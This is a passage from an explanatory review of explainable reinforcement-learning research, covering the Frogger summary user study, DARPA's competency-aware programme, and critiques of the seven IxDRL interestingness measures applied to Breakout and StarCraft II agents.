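Ratings and game levels aren't probabilities, so the researchers first converted them with a Boltzmann distribution. This divides each number by a constant called the temperature and makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between agents. For example, average ratings of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 for three agents become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 1, but 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.1.

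These are the divergences for the ranking of the three agents:

| Clips in the summary | Who reaches advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
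| one of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| one sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A divergence of 0.92 is possible only if the converted answers give about 2% or less of the total to the agent that actually reached the highest levels. With a temperature of 1, viewers would have had to rate that agent about three points lower than the others on average, on a five-point scale, which is hard to believe. The conversion probably enlarged much smaller differences, so the figures are best used to judge whether viewers put the right agent first, not how wrong they were.

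### Why one extreme can mislead

High-vision's behaviour helps explain why viewers misjudged how much help agents needed after seeing frequent situations, and which levels they would reach after seeing infrequent ones. Its most frequent situations are on the road with cars in view, so clips of them show a player stuck in traffic. Viewers rightly concluded that it wouldn't get as far as Optimized, but they seem to have thought that it needed more help than Fear-water. Its least frequent situations are on logs near the left bank of the river, which a frog can reach only after crossing the road. Four clips of those situations make High-vision look like an accomplished player, and viewers apparently ranked it above Optimized.

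Frequency measures how often a situation occurs, but viewers were not told how the clips were chosen, so they could not know that they were seeing rare moments. Sequeira and Gervasio later suggested adding a short description of what each clip is meant to convey and figures on overall performance. A caption such as "this happens about once in 30 games" might have prevented the mistake about High-vision, although they did not test one.

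Clips of difficult moments made viewers' expectations more realistic for a flawed agent but less so for a good one. To judge each agent separately, the researchers used the Hellinger distance, another measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They compared viewers' answers about the level each agent could reach with its results in actual games. For High-vision, the distance was 0.95 with maxima and 0.48 with minima. For Optimized, it rose from 0.27 with maxima to 0.56 with minima, because viewers underestimated an agent they had seen only at its worst. The Pac-Man and Pong studies had chosen clips by how much the decision mattered. The Frogger study adds good evidence that a summary also needs moments when the agent is doing badly, though the user has to know how often such moments occur.

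### Whether both extremes are better than one

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that summaries showing both extremes of an analysis generally give a more accurate picture. Their results support this most clearly for the question of help. Excluding Fear-water, whose distances are a special case, the mixed summary did better than both of the one-sided summaries it draws on in five of six comparisons, and tied with the better one in the sixth. For Optimized, showing only situations where the agent was certain gave a distance of 0.41, showing only uncertain ones gave 0.37, and showing both gave 0.04.

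The mixed summary's advantage is weaker elsewhere. On levels, it beat both of its halves in two of six comparisons and fell between them in the other four. On the questions about regions, it beat both in six of 18 comparisons and did worse than both in three. When viewers had to say where Optimized needed practice, the divergence was 0.01 with maxima and 0.35 with minima, but 0.47 with a mixture of the two.

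In the ranking of the three agents, clips of certain situations alone did as well as any mixture, with 0.09 on levels and 0.02 on help. But the mixtures avoided the worst errors. None had a divergence above 0.23, while minima, frequent and infrequent situations each went above 0.5 at least once. This helps someone who doesn't know what kind of flaw an agent has, and so can't know which one-sided summary would suit it.

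The mixture of frequent and infrequent situations performed best overall. Its divergence for the regions where an agent needs practice was 0.01 for Optimized and 0.04 for High-vision, and it ranked the agents well on both questions. It is also the only one of the three that needs just the visit counts, without value estimates or a record of the agent's choices.

The paper's main conclusion is that no kind of summary gave viewers a correct picture of every agent on every question. The results support this, though the failure is partly due to how one agent was measured.

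### How badly viewers misjudged Fear-water

For Fear-water, the Hellinger distance was 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary, for both levels and help. These values do not show that viewers failed to recognise how weak the agent was, because the formula would have given almost the same result if they had judged it perfectly.

The researchers modelled both the answers and the game results as normal distributions. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020) gives the squared distance between two of these, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

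H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Fear-water ended every test game on level 1 and lost three lives every time, so its true results have no spread. This makes σ₂ 0, so the square root is 0 and H (the distance here, not entropy) is 1, whatever the two means are. Even if the games' results had a standard deviation of 0.0001, and viewers' answers were exactly right on average with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, H would still be 0.986. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these figures about what viewers believed.

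The ranking is better evidence, and it suggests that many viewers recognised the weakest player. When viewers ranked the agents by need for help, seven of the 11 summaries had a divergence of 0.06 or less, which would be hard to achieve unless viewers put Fear-water first. The summaries of minima and of frequent situations failed, as did, to a lesser degree, the summary of uncertain situations and the one with one clip of each kind.

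For the question about where each agent needed practice, the study took the number of deaths in each region as the right answer. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, viewers thought that Fear-water needed practice about equally in every region, when its real difficulty was jumping onto logs. But Fear-water never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly ticked only the river would have disagreed completely with the official answer. The study also left out lives lost to the move limit, which account for most of High-vision's losses, so the practice score misses that agent's main failure.

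The flaw was hard to detect partly because an agent that avoids a task it can't do leaves no failures at that task to count or show in clips. Its trace contains only the consequences of the avoidance, in this case a frog that keeps returning to the traffic. The designer's list of goals revealed the flaw because it added information that wasn't in the trace.

Fear-water's behaviour was also too monotonous for the method to work well. The kind of summary affected ratings of this agent much less than ratings of the others (an effect size of 0.07, compared with 0.32 to 0.40). The method selects extremes, but if all of an agent's values are similar, its minima and maxima hardly differ, and if it always does the same thing, the analysis finds no uncertain situations.

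### One clip of everything, and confidence

The summary with one clip of each kind was the most varied and had 50% more clips than most of the others. But its viewers ranked the agents inaccurately, with divergences of 0.52 on levels and 0.24 on help, and were less confident than viewers of any other kind of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that so much variety confused people. They also suggest that the agents may have seemed worse than they were because half of the clips showed rare or difficult moments. But such moments also made up half of the mixed summaries, which did much better on both rankings, so the proportion alone can't explain the result.

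This summary did fairly well at showing where the agents spent their time, with divergences of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.18. Only the mixture of certain and uncertain situations had a lower worst score. Six different moments may be a fair sample of the places an agent goes, but viewers may still be unable to combine them into a judgement of how good the agent is.

Viewers were most confident after watching a single sequence. The differences in confidence across all 11 kinds were not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.047), but the difference between the sequence and the summary with one of each kind was significant in a pairwise comparison. The paper counts this confidence in the sequence's favour. The sequence helped people rank the agents, but the distance for High-vision's level was 0.91, among the worst. A sequence of the agent overcoming a difficulty must show it succeeding,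 because the sequence ends at a maximum by definition.

High confidence is poor evidence that people have understood an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal using four kinds of explanation. People were right 53.0% of the time with videos of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a forecast of its coming rewards, 28.7% with a verbal description of its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. Guessing would give 25%. Overall, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. More confident people were right more often with the videos but less often with the description of the next action. Accuracy was unrelated to how easy people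 found an explanation or how well they thought they understood it.

### How far the results reach

The study used one game with four actions and a few hundred situations per agent. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that this matters little, because the participants did not know that the players were programs, let alone how they worked. The argument is reasonable for viewers, but it doesn't apply to the earlier step, in which the analyses have to find the right moments. That step relied on visit counts that a larger task wouldn't provide.

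Showing the three agents side by side may also have influenced the answers, since a mediocre player looks better next to a very poor one. The researchers raise this possibility and analysed the rankings partly for that reason. People may also have had their own idea of how a normal player behaves in Frogger. Presenting the agents as human perhaps strengthened it, because a person who repeatedly walks back into traffic seems careless, whereas people might suspect that a program doing the same was given the wrong reward.

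The researchers chose the cutoffs for large and small distances after seeing the results, to pick out cases worth discussing. The distances have no margins of error, and each is based on the answers of about 42 people. The difference between 0.02 and 0.06 is therefore too small to read much into, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.92 is large enough to take seriously.

The viewers had to judge where on the screen an agent struggled, which is a step towards finding the conditions under which it fails. They did not have to say what caused the failures, for instance that High-vision wastes moves whenever distant cars are in view. Sequeira and colleagues did not run a new user study in 2022, when they turned to larger tasks and to the conditions under which behaviour varies, so the evidence from Frogger doesn't extend to the measures they used there.

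## Seven measures for agents built on neural networks

The visit counts used in the Frogger analyses don't work for agents built on neural networks, whose observations hardly ever repeat. An agent playing the Atari game Breakout observes four successive grey images of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers, and moving the ball by one pixel makes a new observation. If the agent visits each situation only once, the action it takes there has a share of 100%, so the counts would make the agent seem perfectly certain everywhere.

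Researchers who study exploration had already met this problem. They reward an agent for reaching situations it has seldom seen, so they need to know how often it has seen them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates how probable each observation is, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that estimate rises after the observation occurs again. If N is the pseudo-count and n the matching total, the estimate should be N/n before the new occurrence and (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it. If the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03, solving the two equations gives N = 1.94 and n = 97, as if the agent had seen this observation about twice before. If the model generalises, a new screen can have a pseudo-count above zero because the agent has seen similar screens. The method is awkward to use because the model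 needs exactly one update per visit, which rules out training it in batches. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out this limitation and proposes another way to estimate pseudo-counts.

Sequeira and Gervasio's measures for neural networks use no counts. At the end of *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, they considered how each Frogger analysis might carry over to neural networks. Certainty about actions would be easy to measure, because a policy network outputs action probabilities. Certainty about what happens next would need a model that predicts the next situation, and frequency would need a model that estimates how familiar an input is. Their later measures largely follow this plan. These measures use the outputs of the agent's networks at one timestep or a few successive ones, so no situation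 has to occur twice.

### The programme that paid for the work

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through a programme on competency-aware machine learning, which it announced in January 2019 in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*. The agency wanted machines to continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. Jiangying Zhou, who managed the programme, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

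SRI won a $4.7 million contract in September 2019, one of four worth $20.9 million in total, according to Military Aerospace's *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. Among other things, the contractors had to find ways for a system to record the conditions it had encountered, summarise its behaviour as general patterns and identify what controls that behaviour. DARPA's page for the programme, *CAML*, which has since ended, also says that existing systems could not communicate the likelihood of success under specific conditions.

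Zhou's two cars report success rates for a named condition, but none of the seven measures is a success rate. A Confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding. The measures come closer to meeting the request to identify what controls behaviour. An analyst can compare them between runs, but still has to connect any differences to conditions such as rain or darkness.

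### From a trained policy to one number per timestep

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy many times from varied starting conditions.
2. Record a trace of each run, including the networks' estimates.
3. Compute each measure for each timestep, as a number from −1 to 1.
4. Look for patterns in these numbers, for instance by grouping traces with similar values.

Sequeira and Gervasio released the software as a toolkit called IxDRL. It works with RLlib, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and includes a viewer that plays recordings and sorts traces by their mean value on any measure.

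Each measure is meant to use only data from the current and earlier timesteps, so that the toolkit could warn an operator while the agent is still running. The scaling breaks this rule, because Value and Goal Conduciveness depend on the highest and lowest estimates in all the traces, and Incongruity depends on the range of rewards observed. Live warnings would require fixing these limits from earlier runs, and values from a new situation might then fall outside them.

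Sequeira and Gervasio describe each number as the "strength" or "amount" of competence along its dimension. This makes some sense for Confidence but not for Riskiness or Stochasticity, since an agent does not become more competent when its surroundings become more random.

The available measures depend on how the agent learned. The toolkit supports policy-gradient, value-based, model-based and distributional algorithms. Model-based algorithms learn to predict the next observation and reward. Distributional algorithms learn a probability distribution over future reward, while ordinary value-based algorithms learn only its average.

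| Measure | Data needed | Algorithms that supply it | Closest Frogger analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | V | value-based, or policy-gradient with a value network | unusually high or low value |
| Confidence | action probabilities | policy-gradient, or value-based if Q is converted to probabilities | execution certainty |
| Goal Conduciveness | V at three successive timesteps | as for Value | transition value |
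| Incongruity | reward, and V at two successive timesteps | as for Value | prediction error |
| Riskiness | Q or action probabilities | value-based or policy-gradient | situations where the next step may change V a lot |
| Stochasticity | probabilities of different returns or next situations | distributional, or model-based with probabilistic models | transition certainty |
| Familiarity | next situation as predicted by several models | model-based with several models | frequency |

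Sequeira and colleagues described the first five measures in 2022, and the 2023 paper added Stochasticity and Familiarity. Only the hopping robot had all seven. The Breakout agent lacked Familiarity, and the StarCraft II agent had just the first five. An agent that controls several things at once has a separate Confidence value for each, and a separate Riskiness value too if its actions are discrete. The StarCraft II agent gives orders to four types of unit, so it has 13 numbers per timestep: four Confidence values, four Riskiness values, the average of each set, and the three measures based on V.

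Some of the Frogger analyses, including sequences and contradictions, have no counterpart among the seven measures. Losing contradictions matters most, because none of the seven uses a designer's list of goals. The patch of grass that the Fear-water agent valued most would receive a Value of 1, which an analyst would read as success.

### Value and Goal Conduciveness

Value shows how good the agent considers its situation. It stretches the agent's estimates so that the lowest in all the traces becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

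Value(t) = 2 × (V(sₜ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) − 1

A high Value suggests the agent is near its goal, and a low Value suggests it is far away. Suppose the courier robot's estimates range from 0.4 to 10. In cell 1 with the door open, V is 7.2, so Value is 2 × 6.8 / 9.6 − 1 = 0.42. With the door shut, V is 0.4 and Value is −1.

Because the scale depends on each agent's own extremes, the same Value means different things for different agents. Even an agent that performs badly scores 1 at the timestep with its highest estimate. The scale is also sensitive to outliers. If a single timestep in the traces had an estimate of 100, Value would fall from 0.42 to −0.86 in cell 1 and from 0.58 to −0.85 in cell 2, where V is 8.0, making the two cells almost impossible to tell apart.

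Goal Conduciveness measures how fast the agent's prospects are changing. Falling values may call for a closer look, and a large jump may point to an outside event that an operator did not expect. The formula is

Goal Conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 × slope)),

where the slope is the change per timestep in v, the agent's estimate V rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Since sin(arctan x) equals x / √(1 + x²), the result always stays between −1 and 1:

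| Rise in v per timestep | Goal Conduciveness |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

The factor of 100 makes slow progress visible. An agent whose v climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 timesteps has a slope of 0.005 and a Goal Conduciveness of 0.45. But a rise of 0.05 scores almost the same as one ten times as large, so the measure is a poor gauge of how serious a sudden event is. In a short task it is nearly always at its limit. Each of the courier robot's moves towards the hatch raises v by about 0.08 or more, so Goal Conduciveness stays at or above 0.99.

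The way the toolkit estimates the slope causes another problem. Sequeira and Gervasio use a backward difference of second-order accuracy, for which the standard formula is

slope = (3v(t) − 4v(t−1) + v(t−2)) / 2

This works well for a smooth curve. Suppose instead that v jumps once, from 0.5 to 0.6, and stays there:

| Timestep | v | Slope | Goal Conduciveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
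| 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.98 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At timestep 5 the measure indicates a steep decline, although v has not fallen. After a sudden drop, the error is reversed and the agent seems to recover at once. The two readings also nearly cancel out when averaged over the trace, so the average barely reflects the kind of event the measure is meant to detect. The simple difference v(t) − v(t−1) would avoid the false reading.

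### Incongruity, or the temporal-difference error

Incongruity compares the agent's previous estimate with what happened next. At timestep t−1 the agent expected a total reward of V(sₜ₋₁). One step later it has received the reward rₜ and expects V(sₜ) from there on. If the earlier estimate was right, it should on average equal rₜ + γV(sₜ). The difference is the temporal-difference error:

Incongruity(t) = (rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)) / (range of rewards observed)

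Many algorithms train their value networks by reducing this error, so a well-trained agent should have an average near 0 in situations like those it trained on. The error is negative when things turn out worse than expected and positive when they turn out better.

When the courier robot moves from cell 1 to cell 2 with the door open, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.0 − 7.2 = 0. If the door closes just as the robot arrives, V drops to 0.4 and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 7.2 = −6.84. Rewards in this task range from 0 to 10, so we divide the error by 10 to get an Incongruity of −0.68.

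An unusual Incongruity value may be due to chance or to a bad estimate. For example, suppose a robot drops half of its parcels at the hatch and correctly estimates its prospects there as 5. Each delivery still produces an error of +5 or −5, so Incongruity is 0.5 or −0.5. Over many deliveries these errors average 0, whereas errors from a bad estimate do not. An analyst therefore needs many similar timesteps before drawing a conclusion from this measure.

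Dividing by the range of rewards does not keep the result between −1 and 1 either, if the range refers to rewards for single steps. An agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and 0 when it falls has a reward range of 1. If it expects another 90 points but falls, its Incongruity is −90. The mismatch between rewards and values is worst in long tasks with many small rewards. A few scores this extreme could dominate the averages used to compare traces.

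### Confidence and Riskiness

Confidence turns evenness, the normalised entropy of the action probabilities, upside down:

Confidence(t) = 1 − 2J

Confidence is 1 when the policy gives all the probability to one action and −1 when it gives every action the same probability. Low Confidence may show where the agent should ask a person for guidance or needs more training. The hopping robot chooses amounts of force from a continuous range, so for that agent Sequeira and Gervasio replaced evenness with a coefficient of dispersion that Lubomir Kostal and Petr Marsalek had proposed for the timing of nerve impulses.

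Riskiness is meant to identify situations where a wrong action would be costly. For value-based agents, Sequeira and Gervasio recommend the gap between the best and worst Q, which is the importance measure from the Pac-Man study. The StarCraft II agent learned no Q, so they used the probabilities of the likeliest action, p₁, and the second likeliest, p₂:

Riskiness(t) = 2 × (p₁ − p₂) − 1

The two measures give these results for a choice between four actions:

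| Action probabilities | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1 | −1 |

With four actions, an agent has a Confidence of 0 when it gives one action a probability of about 0.81 and splits the rest equally among the others, so 0 does not mean that the agent is half sure. If it gives one action a probability of 0.7 and splits the rest equally, its Confidence is negative, and lower than that of an agent that chooses equally between two actions and never takes the other two.

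Sequeira and colleagues expected Riskiness to resemble Confidence most of the time but to be useful when one action is much less likely than all the others, so that an operator could specify when the agent must never take that action. Riskiness can't identify these cases because its formula uses only the two most likely actions. In the fourth row of the table, the policy gives one action zero probability, yet Riskiness is only 0.02 above its minimum. Confidence reflects the excluded action better, since it is −0.58 there and −1 when all four actions are equally likely.

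A more fundamental problem with calculating risk from a policy is that the policy shows which actions the agent prefers but not how much it would lose by taking others. An agent may strongly prefer one action because the others are disastrous or merely because they are slightly slower. The courier robot goes east from cell 3 with probability 0.97 whether the cell has solid walls or a stairwell to the south, so Riskiness is 0.92 in both cases, even though the gap between the best and worst Q rises from 1.71 with the walls to 9 with the stairwell.

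In practice, the policy version adds little to Confidence. Sequeira and colleagues reported the means of both measures for seven groups of StarCraft II traces, and the two means never differed by more than 0.13 in any group. Grouping traces by all the measures therefore counts nearly the same information twice.

### Stochasticity

The last two measures are Familiarity, meant for epistemic uncertainty, and Stochasticity, meant for aleatoric uncertainty. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more learning can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness that learning cannot remove. An agent that has never seen a particular door has epistemic uncertainty about it, and an agent that has watched a thousand coin tosses still has aleatoric uncertainty about the next one.

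Stochasticity requires an agent that estimates how likely different returns are, where a return is the total reward still to come. The Breakout agent, for instance, divides the range from −10 to 10 into 51 possible returns and gives each a probability for every action. The measure uses an index that the sociologist Robert Leik published in 1966 to describe how far people agree when they answer on an ordered scale. For K possible returns in ascending order, the calculation runs as follows:

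1. Add up the probabilities from the lowest return to each return in turn.
2. Replace every total c above 0.5 with 1 − c.
3. Add up the results and multiply by 2 / (K − 1) to get the index D.

D is 0 when one return is certain and 1 when the lowest and highest each have a probability of 0.5. The toolkit's formula, which it averages over all the actions, is

Stochasticity = 1 − 4 × |D − 0.5|

With five possible returns, −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, it gives the following:

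| Probabilities of the five returns | D | Stochasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The printed formula gives the minimum Stochasticity both to a certain outcome and to an even gamble between the best and worst possible returns. Changing the odds to 75 to 25 makes the outcome easier to predict, yet raises Stochasticity from its minimum to its maximum. The formula seems to assume that uncertainty is greatest when the probabilities are evenly spread, and equal probabilities across 51 possible returns do give 0.96. But a measure of uncertainty should not give an even gamble between the best and worst returns the same value as a certain outcome. Using 2D − 1 instead would give −1 for certainty and 1 for the even gamble.

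The flaw does no harm while D stays below 0.5, because Stochasticity then rises steadily with D. It therefore does not affect an agent whose estimates cluster around one return, as the Breakout agent's did. It would matter in tasks where the outcome depends on a single event, and those are also the tasks where an operator would most want a warning.

The measure also reflects more than the environment's randomness. A return depends on the agent's later actions, so a policy that chooses them randomly spreads out the possible returns even in a deterministic environment. The average also includes actions the agent would never take. If one of four actions leads to a lottery and the agent always avoids it, the lottery still has a weight of one quarter in the average.

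### Familiarity and disagreement between models

A model's error in predicting what comes next can indicate how new a situation is to an agent, but this measure is unreliable when outcomes are random. If a machine drops half of its parcels by chance, a model will keep mispredicting the next drop however much data it has seen, so the situation will always seem new. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports that when randomness was added to the effects of actions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration method based on prediction error deteriorated faster than the paper's own method, which is based on pseudo-counts.

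Familiarity avoids the problem by using an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task separately, usually from different random samples of the agent's experience. Where there is plenty of data, all the models arrive at similar predictions. For the machine that drops parcels, each of them predicts a drop with a probability of about 0.5, so they agree even though none can predict the next one. Where data is scarce, each model fills the gap in its own way and their predictions diverge. The formula is

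Familiarity(t) = 1 − 2 × (average distance between two models' predictions of the next situation),

with distances from 0 to 1. The average covers all K² ordered pairs of K models, including each model paired with itself. Suppose that two of three models make the same prediction and the third is at a distance of 0.3 from both. Four of the nine pairs then have a distance of 0.3 and the other five have a distance of 0. The average is 0.133 and Familiarity is 0.73.

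Low Familiarity suggests that the agent has had little experience of similar situations and may need to explore them further. The lowest possible value depends on the number of models, because the calculation includes each model's distance from itself, which is always 0. Even if every two different models were a distance of 1 apart, Familiarity would fall only to 0 with two models and to −0.6 with five. A threshold chosen for one ensemble therefore doesn't suit an ensemble of another size.

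For models that each predict a single next situation, the toolkit uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. If one model predicts speeds of 1 and 2 for two robot joints and another predicts 10 and 20, their cosine distance is 0, which counts as perfect agreement. For the hopping robot, whose models output probabilities for the next situation, the toolkit compares those probabilities instead.

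Agreement is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with the same design and training runs may all make the same mistake about something missing from those runs. If the door was always open while the courier robot trained, every model may have learned that going east from cell 2 leads to cell 3, regardless of the door input. The models would then agree even when the robot faces a shut door, and Familiarity would be high in a situation the robot had never seen.

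Incongruity and Familiarity closely resemble some of the rewards that researchers give agents to make them explore. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) groups prediction error and uncertainty under curiosity, and puts rewards for visiting sparsely sampled situations in a separate family. Exploration rewards change what the agent does, whereas an interestingness measure does not change the policy and helps a person decide where to look. This difference affects what should count as interesting. According to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, common approaches agree that an object stops being interesting once there is nothing new to learn about it. By that standard, a coin toss is uninteresting and an exploring agent should ignore it, but an operator may still need to know that a mission's success depends on one.

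### The robot that pushes at a shut door

A robot that pushes confidently at a shut door, with its value estimate stuck at 8, showed earlier that neither evenness nor V has to reveal a failure. The courier robot's data supply five of the seven measures, so we can check whether any of them would. Here are a robot on its way through the open door, an undecided robot that has been in front of the shut door for several moves, and one that has been pushing at it for just as long:

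| | Door open, cell 3 | Door shut, undecided | Door shut, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| V now and one step earlier | 9.0, 8.0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 8.0, 8.0 |
| Probability of going east | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Value | 0.79 | −1 | 0.58 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | −1 | 0.76 |
| Riskiness | 0.92 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Goal Conduciveness | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Incongruity | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Value, Confidence and Riskiness are similar for the pushing robot and the successful one. Goal Conduciveness distinguishes them, because an agent's prospects should improve as it makes progress. But a reading of 0 is common in long tasks, and an analyst looking for extreme values would overlook it.

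Incongruity is more informative. A reward worth 8 now should be worth more one step later, because it is closer, so if the estimate stays at 8 and no reward arrives, each step has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8, or −0.08 after scaling. This is far smaller than the −0.68 when the door closed in front of the robot, so a search for the most extreme timesteps would miss it. An average over the run would detect it, because the error has the same sign each time. The persistent error suggests that the robot had little or no training in front of the shut door, since further training there would have lowered V until the error disappeared.

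## A StarCraft II agent whose success depends on its units

Sequeira and colleagues first tried the new measures on an agent that fights a small battle in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The battle starts from a different position each time, and some positions are much harder than others. The researchers designed these differences, so they could check whether the measures identified conditions that matter. They computed Value, Confidence, Goal Conduciveness, Riskiness and Incongruity for every timestep. Then they grouped traces with similar measurements and looked for features of the battle that predict each measure.

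### The battle and its random start

The agent commands the Blue force at the bottom of a map and has to destroy the Red force's command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there. The two outer lanes each contain a building guarded by Red units. If Blue destroys the guards, the building disappears and Blue usually receives new units in its place. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, a companion paper on logical descriptions of strategies, list the random choices behind each starting position:

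| Part of the starting position | How the game sets it |
|---|---|
| Blue's first units | Marines or Marauders, two kinds of infantry |
| Lanes | impassable terrain blocks each of the three with probability 0.5 |
| Defence of the command centre | two dug-in tanks with probability 0.5 |
| Red reinforcements | arrive with probability 0.5, between timesteps 20 and 100 |
| Side buildings | two different ones out of Barracks, Engineering Bay, Factory and Starport |
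| Guards of the side buildings | Marauders, Marines or Hellions, a different kind at each building |

The Barracks gives Blue more infantry, and the Engineering Bay gives it nothing. The Factory provides Siege Tanks (armoured ground units), and the Starport provides Banshees (attack aircraft). Banshees are by far the most useful of these because they fly over obstacles and no Red unit can shoot at aircraft. An agent that captures the Starport and uses its Banshees sensibly should always win.

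If all four buildings are equally likely, half of the battles have a Starport. Terrain blocks all three lanes in one battle out of eight, and then only Banshees can reach the command centre. About one battle in 16 therefore has blocked lanes and no Starport, which makes it impossible to win.

The agent observes the map as a grid of 192 × 144 cells. At each timestep it gives one order to each of the four unit types it may have, and all units of that type carry it out, so it can't send half of its Marines left and half right. It can order them to attack the nearest Red unit of a chosen type, to move to one of nine places while ignoring enemies, or to do nothing. It receives a large reward for destroying the command centre and smaller ones for gaining units and destroying Red units. It receives penalties for losing units and for each timestep. A battle ends when the command centre is destroyed,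 when Blue has no units left or after 250 timesteps.

### The record over 1,000 traces

Sequeira and colleagues recorded 1,000 traces of the trained agent, averaging 160 timesteps each. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of them, lost all its units in 25%, and ran out of time in the other 39%.

The task is hard, which helps explain the agent's 36% success rate. In the companion paper, a program with hand-written rules destroyed the command centre in 52% of battles, an agent that chose orders at random in 4%, and another trained agent, with a somewhat different set of orders, in 13%. These comparisons are rough because the papers sampled their battles separately. Still, this agent had clearly learned something that works in some battles and not in others, so it is suitable for studying the conditions under which an agent succeeds.

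The researchers first looked at averages over the course of a trace. The agent seemed to collect its rewards in the first half and then wander, and its Confidence declined over time. These averages can mislead because a trace stops when the agent wins. Suppose an agent has a Confidence of 0.8 throughout a battle that it wins at timestep 80, and a Confidence of 0 throughout another that lasts 250 timesteps. The average at each timestep is 0.4 until timestep 80 and 0 afterwards, although Confidence never changed in either battle. If the researchers averaged their traces this way, part of the decline may come from successful traces ending early.

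Averaging by unit type was more informative. The agent was very confident in its orders to Banshees and much less confident in its orders to Siege Tanks. This suggested that the agent's competence depends on which units it has, but it didn't show which battles go wrong.

### The distance between two traces

To group the traces, the researchers used dynamic time warping to measure how much each pair differed. This technique aligns two sequences before comparing them, which helps because traces have different lengths and the same events may happen at different times. One trace might have Banshees from timestep 40 and another from timestep 90, so comparing the traces at matching timesteps would not work well. Koschke and Steinbeck (2021), in *Clustering Paths With Dynamic Time Warping*, use the same technique to compare people's eye movements across a screen or their routes through a virtual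 world.

In the StarCraft II study, it works as follows:

1. Describe each timestep by the agent's 13 interestingness numbers.
2. Define the distance between two timesteps as the square root of the sum of the 13 squared differences.
3. Match every timestep of one trace with at least one timestep of the other, without ever going back in time.
4. Among all the possible matchings, find the one with the smallest total distance. That total is the distance between the two traces.

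There is no need to try every matching. If D(i, j) is the smallest total for the first i timesteps of one trace and the first j of the other, and d(i, j) is the distance between those two timesteps, then

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1),

so a computer can fill in a table of these totals from the beginning of the traces to the end.

Suppose there is only one measure, with values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 in one trace and 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in the other. The best matching pairs both values of 0.8 in the first trace with the 0.8 in the second, so these pairs have a difference of 0. It then pairs the 0.2 with each of the three values of 0.3, and each of these pairs has a difference of 0.1. The distance is the sum of the differences, 0.3.

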